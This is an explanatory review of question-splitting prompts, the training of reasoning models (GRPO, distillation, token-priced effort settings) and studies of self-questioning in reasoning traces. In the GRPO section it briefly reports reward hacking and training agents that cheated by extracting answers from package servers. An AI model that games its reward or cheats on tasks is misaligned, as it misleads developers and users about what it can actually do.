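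On high-school physics questions, step-back prompting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2L from 66.4% to 73.2%, while "Let's think step by step" gave 65.0%. For GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning produced most of the gain, raising accuracy from 69.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% for step-back prompting. In chemistry, GPT-4 scored almost the same with the two prompts, at 85.3% and 85.6%. Step-back prompting helped most on questions about events at particular times. PaLM-2L answered 41.5% of these correctly by itself, 57.4% when it searched with the original question, and 68.7% when it also searched with the step-back question.

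Extra questions can also introduce errors. For PaLM-2L in physics, Zheng and colleagues reported a figure of 20.5% for errors that step-back prompting corrected and 11.9% for new errors it introduced. These are probably percentages of all the questions, since the difference is close to the overall gain of 7 points. The model rarely made mistakes in naming the principle, and more than 90% of the remaining errors came when it applied the principle.

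SQuARE, a method from Intel Labs, simply fixes the number of questions. Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues (2025), in *SQuARE*, told the model to write and briefly answer three questions of its own, and only then to answer the real one. They tried it on 200 questions from each of three factual datasets, with passages from Wikipedia in the prompt. The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, which had passages too, came out as follows:

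| Dataset | Model | Chain-of-thought prompting | SQuARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 92.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 33.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| ASQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9 | 26.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 31.9 | 31.7 |

The small Llama models gained a few points almost everywhere. GPT-4o gained 4 points on TriviaQA and nothing on the other two. These differences are rough because there were so few questions, and the smallest model's gain on TriviaQA amounts to two questions out of 200. Asking five or ten questions instead of three helped the 8-billion-parameter model slightly on TriviaQA and made it slightly worse on ASQA.

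It's also unclear why the method works when it does. In one published example, the model has to give the nationality of the anthropologists Alfred Gell and Edmund Leach. It asks itself about their fields of study and the positions they held, which aren't steps towards the answer. But its first question happens to describe Gell as "a British social anthropologist", so the answer is already in the text. This looks more like gathering relevant material than breaking the problem into smaller questions.

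### What splitting costs

Suppose a problem splits into five sub-questions, the final answer needs all of them, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A model that could answer the original question directly 80% of the time would do worse with this split. To reach 95% overall, the model would need to get each sub-question right about 99% of the time. Splitting therefore helps only if the sub-questions are much easier than the original question.

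Errors on sub-questions are rarely independent. A model that misreads the problem may get several wrong at once, so the chance of getting them all right is somewhat higher than the product of the individual accuracies. A search engine can raise the accuracy of individual sub-answers, which has a large effect on that chance when there are many sub-questions.

A model can also split the question wrongly, and correct sub-answers can't repair that. Suppose it approaches the Taft question by asking when Kamerlingh Onnes won the Nobel Prize and who was president at the time. It correctly answers 1913 and Woodrow Wilson, but the final answer is wrong. Checking each sub-answer would not reveal the mistake.

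How often this happens depends on the questions and the model. Su and colleagues, whose method also begins by splitting the question, examined a sample of its errors. A faulty split caused 26% of the 50 errors on MuSiQue but only 3% of the 37 on 2WikiMultihopQA. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, a large open-weight model, wrote usable splits in most cases, but that automatic splits are less dependable with weaker models. Even the human-checked splits used in its main experiments did not make up for facts the models lacked. They did make the models better at saying they didn't know, which could make splitting worthwhile for some uses.

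A model can split a problem well and answer each smaller question correctly, but combine the answers wrongly. One of the 13 SCAN commands that the model got wrong with least-to-most prompting required running around to the right three times. The model worked out that one time around takes four repetitions of "turn right, run", but then wrote nine repetitions for three times around instead of twelve.

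Splitting also uses more tokens, especially when each sub-task needs its own request to the model. Liu and colleagues tested a method that writes a plan, marks which sub-tasks depend on each other, and runs them separately. It had the best average score of the six methods they compared, but used about four times as many tokens as the methods that do everything in one request. On one writing task, a simpler version that runs its steps in order used ten times as many tokens as the single-request method that used the most. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini choose the method for each task, and switch if a check rejected the answer, it settled on a single request about 85% of the time.

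### Which questions divide well

Splitting works best when the wording of the question already shows where to divide it. A SCAN command consists of shorter commands joined by words like "and" and "after", and a list of words is already in pieces. The parts are also clear in factual questions that chain or compare known things. For example, "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?" needs two ages and a comparison. Zhou and colleagues found large gains from least-to-most prompting on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions about numbers in a passage, and attribute them to most DROP problems being trivial to divide. On the football questions, accuracy rose from 59.6% with chain-of-thought prompting to 73.4% with least-to-most.

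Math word problems are harder to split because most of the difficulty is in finding the right sub-questions. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the sub-questions themselves, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed, but they remark that people who can split a problem this way have essentially solved it already. The examples in a splitting prompt also have to match the kind of problem. Examples of splitting math word problems did not teach the model to split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires recognizing that the answer depends on when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented.

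Splitting a task into parts can also help when the parts are independent. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a story containing the answers to ten trivia questions. It scored 51.3% with chain-of-thought prompting and 63.9% when it planned the parts and handled them separately. On GSM8K, the same method scored about 3 points below chain-of-thought prompting.

Smaller models tend to gain more than larger ones from prompts that ask for decomposition. SQuARE shows this pattern, and *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (2026) found that such prompts worked well on both of the small models it tested. On one of them, Google's Gemma, a prompt that gave the model an expert role and a clear overall goal did even better. So a detailed split may not be the best option for a small model that is capable enough.

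### Reasoning models

The scores above come from ordinary models. Reasoning models have a smaller compositionality gap even without a special prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models of the same generation, allowing the reasoning models 2,000 reasoning tokens. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek's models, at 41% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training therefore seems to do some of what self-ask does, and reasoning models often ask themselves questions in their traces without being prompted to. A prompt might still reduce the gap that remains.

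As of December 2026, no published test seems to compare self-ask, least-to-most, step-back prompting or SQuARE with a plain question on a reasoning model. Liu and colleagues came closest. They took small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning and had them either write or carry out plans for solving competition math problems. At all three sizes, the reasoning versions carried out plans better than the ordinary versions did. They were less reliable as planners. The two smaller ones wrote far fewer plans in an invalid format than their ordinary counterparts, but the largest wrote more. No reasoning model received the whole problem at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting the problem helped.

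## How are models trained to reason before answering, and what does an effort setting change?

A model learns to reason at length by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. The developer has the model attempt each problem many times, checks the final answers, and adjusts the model to make reasoning like that in the correct attempts more likely. Most of the effort settings whose workings developers have disclosed come from also penalizing the model during this training for the tokens it writes, with a smaller penalty at higher effort.

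### Keeping the steps that worked

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, used a simple version of the procedure two years before o1. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, as in chain-of-thought prompting, and had a model write out steps for many problems with known answers. They kept the steps that led to right answers. For the problems the model got wrong, they gave it the right answer and prompted it to write steps that led there. They then fine-tuned the model on both sets of steps, meaning they continued its training on those texts, and repeated the process with the improved model. The method needs only the answers and a few examples, so nobody had to write thousands of solutions by hand.

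The method has two weaknesses that also matter for its successors. First, the model has to get some problems right at the start, or it has nothing to learn from. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not start learning this way even on arithmetic. Second, bad reasoning can reach the right answer by luck. On a yes-or-no question this happens about half the time, so the method keeps many bad explanations.

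### Sixteen attempts at each question

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference work on how developers train models after pretraining, calls DeepSeek-R1 the clearest documentation of a recipe for training reasoning models. Alibaba and Xiaomi have followed that recipe for some of their own models.

R1-Zero is the clearest example of the training method. In each training step, the model wrote 16 complete responses to each of 32 questions, and software graded all 512. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one, which is easy if the model has to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box. In programming, it ran the code against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did placing the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

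The training algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, because it scores the 16 responses against each other. Suppose four are right and twelve are wrong. Count 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignore the formatting reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

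right: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

Training then makes the tokens in the four correct responses more likely and the tokens in the other twelve less likely, in proportion to these scores. If only one response is right, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of any token, and it penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

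Each score applies to a whole response, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct response and discourages careful reasoning that goes wrong only on the last line. But R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, on about 5.3 million responses. Over that many responses, useful reasoning steps should appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, and the effects of the rest should mostly average out.

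DeepSeek decided against using another neural network to judge the reasoning because, in large-scale reinforcement learning, models tend to find outputs that score well with such a judge without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Automatic checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents in training frequently tried to cheat, for instance by extracting answers from servers that distribute software packages.

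The reward also explains why R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer. It did not depend on length, so training reinforced any habit that made a right answer more likely, however many tokens it took.

The result was accurate but hard to read, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one trace. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 itself in several stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning.
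2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The extra reward slightly lowered the model's scores.
3. It sampled many responses from this model, discarded the bad ones, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) puts this set at about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning of 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 included rewards for helpfulness and safety, which other models assigned, because *DeepSeek-R1* found that more of this training can lead to reward hacking.

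The third stage is much like STaR on a larger scale.

### Learning from another model's traces

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student receives a question with the teacher's trace and answer, and learns to predict that text token by token, as in ordinary training. The student doesn't have to generate its own attempts for grading.

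DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen models learned from about 800,000 samples selected with R1. DeepSeek reported that these models did better than the small models it had tried training directly with reinforcement learning.

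STaR's trouble with GPT-2 suggests why, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen right answers that the model already produces sometimes. If a small model fails all 16 attempts at a hard problem, it learns nothing from that problem, whereas a trace from R1 gives it a complete solution to imitate.

Large models also learn from other models. The AI company Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. After pretraining, it fine-tuned Inkling on text from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and then spent most of the post-training computing power on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek ends its training with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had more than 40 teachers, and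 the best one for each subject could come from a different stage of development.

### Putting a price on tokens

To make one model offer several levels of effort, a developer can state the level in the prompt and train the model on a reward like this:

reward = correctness − price(level) × number of reasoning tokens

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty decreases as the effort setting increases.

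Suppose, using invented numbers, that every additional 1,000 tokens halves the model's chance of being wrong on some problem. The three right-hand columns give the average reward under three different penalties per 1,000 tokens.

| Trace length | Chance of a right answer | Low effort, price 0.20 | Medium effort, price 0.10 | High effort, price 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
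| 2,000 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 3,000 | 87.5% | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 | 93.8% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 5,000 | 96.9% | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The best length is 2,000 tokens at low effort, 3,000 at medium and 4,000 at high. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the next 1,000 tokens raise the chance of success by more than the penalty for using them. The third thousand adds 12.5 percentage points, which is more than a penalty of 10 points but less than one of 20.

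With the same token penalties, the best length varies by problem. If the model is already right 99% of the time after 1,000 tokens, it should stop there at all three levels, since more reasoning can add at most one percentage point of accuracy. On a harder problem, where halving the chance of error takes 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the best length at high effort rises to 7,000 tokens. At low effort it falls to 1,000, which leaves the model with about a one-in-five chance of being right, because further reasoning would add less to the reward than the token penalty would subtract. A model trained this way can therefore adapt to difficulty within a level, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe, but at low effort the reward may also teach it to give up early on hard problems.

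The right size for a length penalty is hard to choose. *SmartThinker* (2025), which trains models with such penalties, found that a large penalty removed useful steps of a derivation along with the redundant checking, while a small one left the padding in place.

### One recipe in detail

The fullest published account of an effort setting is the one for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek begins the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, with a line that gives an effort value b between 1 and 100 and explains that higher values request more thorough reasoning. During training, the model writes several responses to each question at each of a few values of b. The price per token is

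k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)

where b_min is the lowest effort value used in training, k₀ is the price at that value, and τ controls how quickly the price falls. Each increase of τ in the effort value cuts the price to about 37% of what it was.

In the table above, each additional 1,000 tokens helped half as much as the previous 1,000, so each halving of the per-token penalty made the best trace 1,000 tokens longer. In general, if the benefit of further reasoning shrinks at a constant rate, dividing the per-token penalty by a constant factor adds a constant number of tokens. DeepSeek chose this curve so that equal steps on the effort scale should add roughly equal amounts of reasoning to a given problem, though it presents this as an approximation. It also caps the total penalty, so a trace that reaches the cap can grow longer without further penalty.

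DeepSeek also changes GRPO so that it compares each response only with others to the same question at the same effort value. Under the length penalties in the table, a correct low-effort response of 2,000 tokens scores 0.60 and a correct high-effort response of 4,000 tokens scores 0.80, although both have exactly the length their level calls for. Comparing them directly would mark the low-effort response down because its tokens are penalized more heavily.

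The setting then controls length quite smoothly, even at values that DeepSeek never used in training. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased average output from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems. The proportional increases are similar, but the first is about 7,000 tokens and the second 57,000, so a developer can't predict a token count from an effort value without knowing the kind of problem.

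Average accuracy on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3% across that range, while the output became roughly 2.5 times as long. Most of the improvement is reached by settings between 60 and 80, which use less than half the tokens of the maximum setting. When the model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row, output length rises steadily with effort, but success often levels off or dips at intermediate settings.

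Inkling's training also combined an effort level in the system message with a varying penalty per token. Over more than 30 million attempts, its reasoning became terser, dropping grammatical words but remaining comprehensible. Thinking Machines did not set out to train for this and attributes it to the pressure for efficiency alone. A token penalty can therefore shorten a reasoning trace by changing how the model phrases its steps, without removing any of them, so the drop in tokens may overstate the reduction in reasoning.

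### Other ways to produce the same labels

Developers have arrived at effort levels by several routes. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the disclosed ones as background to their own tests of effort settings. Here they are, together with DeepSeek's newer recipe:

| Model | How the developer produces different amounts of reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models from 2025 | Trains the model to follow effort keywords in the system prompt |
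| Qwen3, from Alibaba | Interrupts the reasoning while the model is answering |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Trains specialists with different length penalties and different limits on how much text they can handle, then distils them into one model |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | States an effort value from 1 to 100 and lowers the price per token as the value rises |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | Penalises the model for exceeding a token budget set for each problem |
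| Inkling, from Thinking Machines | States an effort value on a continuous scale and varies the price per token |

If training penalizes every token, the model can always get slightly more reward by finishing sooner. Kimi K3 is penalized only when it exceeds its token budget, so it has less reason to be brief on a problem that it can solve well within the limit. In agent tasks, Moonshot's budget also covers the text of the model's instructions to its tools, which keeps the model from avoiding the penalty by moving its reasoning into those instructions.

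Unlike these methods, Qwen3's interruption happens after training. Software enforces the limit, so the model doesn't need to learn what the budget means. But the limit can cut off reasoning at any point, including just before the step that would have solved the problem, whereas a model trained with a penalty for longer reasoning can learn to finish its reasoning on its own.

The software that runs a model can also shorten or lengthen its reasoning. In s1, a method that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2025, the software stops the reasoning early by inserting the marker that normally closes it, and the model goes on to its answer. To extend the reasoning, the software blocks that marker when the model is about to produce it and adds the word "Wait" instead, which usually leads the model to re-examine what it has written. Someone using a commercial service through a chat window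 cannot apply this technique because they do not control the software that runs the model.

L1, which Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck introduced in 2025, trains a model to follow a token count given in the prompt. The training data include this count, and the reward depends on how the response's length compares with it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that one version, L1-Exact, aims for the stated count, and the other, L1-Max, treats it as a maximum.

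Anyone who sets a token limit has to guess how hard the question is. A limit of 4,000 tokens is generous for a school arithmetic problem and far too low for a problem from MathArena Apex. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), at Amazon Web Services, raised this objection and trained a model that lets the user request a fraction of the tokens it currently uses. The same setting therefore produces short traces on easy questions and long ones on hard questions.

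None of the disclosed training recipes guarantees that a model will solve every problem at a higher effort level that it solves at a lower one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the length-based rewards, which train the model to trade off length against its chance of success but don't determine whether a particular long trace ends better than a particular short one.

### What the settings look like in late 2026

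Commercial providers reveal less about training than developers of open models do, but they document their effort settings in detail. The main trend in these settings has been from token numbers to named levels.

Developers control how much the Gemini 2.5 models reason by setting a thinking budget, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be anything from 128 to 32,768 tokens. Google warns that the model may overshoot or undershoot the budget. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google recommends thinking levels instead. A request to a Gemini 3 model that contains both a level and a budget returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

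Anthropic introduced its effort parameter as a test feature in November 2025, for Claude Opus 4.5 only, with three levels. At the time, developers could set both an effort level and a thinking budget, but adaptive thinking has since replaced the fixed budget. Sun and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, using adaptive thinking with an effort level at every setting except "none", which turned reasoning off.

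Developers cannot turn off reasoning in several recent OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol all reject the effort value "none". OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode for difficult tasks, in which the model does more work on each answer and uses more tokens. The effort level still applies, so a developer can combine pro mode with medium effort.

| Models | Levels | Default | Can a developer turn reasoning off? |
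|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model accepts only some | Medium on most | Not on the four models named above |
| Anthropic's Claude models with adaptive thinking | low, medium, high, xhigh and max | High | Yes on Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium and high | High | No |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | minimal, low, medium and high | Medium | Not with certainty, though "minimal" comes close |

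Many developers never change the default effort setting, so two companies' models can differ in speed, cost and accuracy partly because one defaults to high effort and the other to medium.

An effort setting changes how an agent acts as well as how long it reasons. Anthropic's effort parameter affects all the tokens in a response, including visible text and tool calls. At lower levels, Claude tends to combine several operations into one tool call and to act without first explaining its plan. Sun and colleagues measured a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software repair tasks that the model solved at every level. Going from low to xhigh effort roughly doubled the average number of model calls, from 14.7 to 28.4. Each call also processes the growing record of the agent's earlier steps, so input costs rise along with reasoning costs.

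The names of effort levels aren't comparable between companies. DeepSeek's public service offers V4.1-Flash at low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100 on its internal scale, so its "low" is already halfway up. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has no level between "none" and "high". If two models both run at "high", we know only that each is set above some lower option of its own.

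## Do reasoning models ask themselves questions without being told to?

Reasoning models ask themselves questions without being told to, far more often than ordinary models do. However, the questions researchers have counted in reasoning traces include many kinds, such as those that try out an idea or doubt a result, whereas a self-ask prompt makes the model ask for a fact it needs next. There is fairly strong evidence that training teaches models to check their work and change course, but weaker evidence that it teaches them to break a problem into parts, except in models trained to do so.

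### Questions on 8,262 problems

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares traces from two reasoning models with traces from ordinary models that share their base: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The traces cover 8,262 problems, including logic puzzles, hard mathematics and graduate-level science. Ordinary models don't normally write a trace, so the researchers prompted them to reason in a marked block before answering, as the LessWrong post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* explains. The study therefore compares trained reasoning with chain-of-thought prompting, which is a harder test than comparing it with direct answering.

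The researchers then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four habits typical of conversation in each trace. They estimated how much more likely a reasoning model was to show each habit than its ordinary counterpart on the same problem, adjusting for trace length because any habit is more likely to appear in a longer trace. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Habit | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
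|---|---|---|
| Posing a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to a different idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Disagreeing with an earlier idea | No increase reported | +29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting ideas | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Model size doesn't explain the difference. The four ordinary models in the study ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and none of them showed these habits often.

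R1 also showed the habits more on harder problems. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty by having Gemini rate each problem from 1 to 7 and by counting how many of the four ordinary models got it wrong. R1 showed the habits often on graduate-level science questions and almost never on simple true-or-false expressions. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart that the problems where R1 showed the habits had an average difficulty of 3.6, compared with 2.3 for the others.

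### What the judge counted as a question

Gemini counted any question that the text went on to answer, including patterns like "What if...? Then..." and "Let's try X...? This gives us Y". It would count a question that divides the problem, such as "When did physicists discover superconductivity?", and also one that only tests a move, such as "What if I multiply first? Then I get 60." The increases of 35 and 46 points cover both kinds, so they don't measure how often reasoning models split a problem into smaller ones.

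Gemini may also have miscounted. Kim and colleagues compared its counts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a human rater, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. For posing and answering questions, Gemini scored 0.856 against GPT-5.2 but only 0.634 against the human. Random mistakes would tend to blur a 35-point difference, but a bias could create one, for instance if Gemini tends to see questioning in the chatty style of reasoning traces. Gemini's agreement with the human was lower still, at 0.559, on how often a trace set a sub-goal, which is closer to decomposition.

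Kim and colleagues also tried to estimate how much these habits contribute to accuracy. They used a set of linked equations to divide the reasoning models' advantage among several possible routes, and attributed a little over 20% of it to conversational habits and social roles such as asking and disagreeing. This analysis is correlational, so reinforcement learning could make a model both more accurate and more conversational without the conversation causing the accuracy. The LessWrong post, which is favorable to the study overall, also says the analysis can't prove causation.

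A more direct test used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations (the values passed between its layers) while it generates text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the researchers found an activation pattern linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!" They tested the effect of steering with this pattern on 1,024 puzzles from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

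Strengthening the surprise pattern raised the model's puzzle-solving accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also added about two question-and-answer sequences and almost six checks of a result per trace. Because the intervention changed several behaviors at once, we can't attribute the gain in accuracy to the questions in particular.

### Training that rewards only the answer

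Kim and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to test whether self-questioning would increase when no part of the reward depended on it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles. This 3-billion-parameter model is a base model, meaning it has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. A correct answer earned 90% of the reward, and putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers earned the other 10%.

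Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer sequences became more common first, followed by changes of approach and disagreement. Attempts to reconcile competing ideas hardly increased. At step 40 the model mechanically listed combinations of numbers, but by step 120 its output included lines such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers".

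So self-questioning can grow without anyone requesting or rewarding it. It is less clear whether it caused the gain in accuracy. Countdown favors trying many combinations, and a model that does this will naturally write "what if" more often. Changes of approach also became rarer after about step 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on solutions to the same puzzles before reinforcement learning. One copy learned from dialogues between two to four invented characters, and the other from ordinary step-by-step solutions. At step 40, the dialogue copy solved about 38% of the puzzles and the other copy 28%, though their accuracy later converged. With Llama-3.2-3B the gap lasted longer, and by step 150 the dialogue copy solved 40% and the other 18%.

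This is the best evidence in the study that the format itself helps, but the two formats differ in more than the number of voices. In the published examples, the speakers in the dialogue try a combination that gives 20, notice that the target is 32 and start again, while the ordinary solution goes straight to the right answer. The copy trained on dialogues may have learned faster because it saw failed attempts and recoveries, regardless of the number of voices. Dialogue training also sped up later learning on a different task, spotting false political headlines, but that comparison was with a model that had no extra fine-tuning.

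Most of this training evidence comes from 3-billion-parameter models on one number puzzle, whereas the models in the big count have 32 billion and 671 billion parameters.

### More checking, fewer sub-goals

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted four habits in the output of small models: checking a result, backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), setting sub-goals, and working backwards from the target. Of these, only setting sub-goals resembles decomposition prompting.

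"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B after the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before the training, Qwen had more often checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target. Its score improved as checking and backtracking increased. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it found one that worked. This suggests that written self-questioning can be a stage in learning to search, and that a model may need less of it once it has learned.

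To test whether the habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, and it did equally well when the example solutions ended in wrong answers. When the examples contained only meaningless placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35%, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the improvement.

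When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened sub-goal setting and working backwards. In Kim and colleagues' training run, sub-goal setting also declined slowly after rising a little.

Countdown may be a poor test of whether models learn to set sub-goals. With four numbers, it is hard to know which intermediate result to aim for before trying several, so there isn't much to plan. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to vary by task and suggest studying coding and creative writing. They also found that sub-goal setting survived training when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Still, these results don't support the idea that rewarding right answers automatically teaches a model to break problems into parts.

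Counts from larger models leave the question open. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five models distilled from R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary models wrote 14.4. More of the distilled models' sentences backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example, and fewer brought in outside knowledge. None of the study's six sentence categories was for setting a sub-goal.

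Gandhi and colleagues also searched 200,000 mathematical documents of the kind used in pretraining and found little checking or backtracking. When they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text with many examples of both, it again learned as well as Qwen. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a habit, like a right answer, only if the model already produces it.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

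If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, a base model should already be able to reason in roughly the right way and mainly lack the ability to tell when to use each reasoning skill. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by trying to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights.

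A small neural network first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 groups, based on the model's activations. The groups correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. The researchers then learned one direction for each group, which is a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

When given a new problem, the base model and the reasoning model run side by side on the same text. If both predict the same next token, the software keeps it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step should come next. The software then adds the direction for that kind of step to the base model's activations, at a strength set by another small network, and the base model produces the token.

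The score for this combination is the share of the gap in accuracy that it closes:

recovery = (steered model − base model) ÷ (reasoning model − base model)

For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the GSM8K math problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a reasoning model trained from it, solved 97.2%, and the steered base model solved 95.5%. Steering therefore closed about 94% of the gap. The following table gives the share of the gap closed for all nine pairs on GSM8K and two sets of harder competition-style problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned through reinforcement learning alone, while the R1-Distill models learned by imitating R1's traces.

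| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
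| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues put the average at roughly 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% figure matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500, and including the third set lowers it to about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones.

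The first half of that conclusion is weaker on the harder problems, where steering closed only about half of the gap for the 7-billion and 32-billion models. The smallest models and the easiest test therefore raise the average considerably. The two 0.5-billion models were also only about 10 points apart on the harder sets, which makes it easier to close a large share of the gap.

The second half is less certain because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, a low recovery could also mean that the method failed to find directions that exist. Their groups of reasoning steps also lean towards mathematics, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

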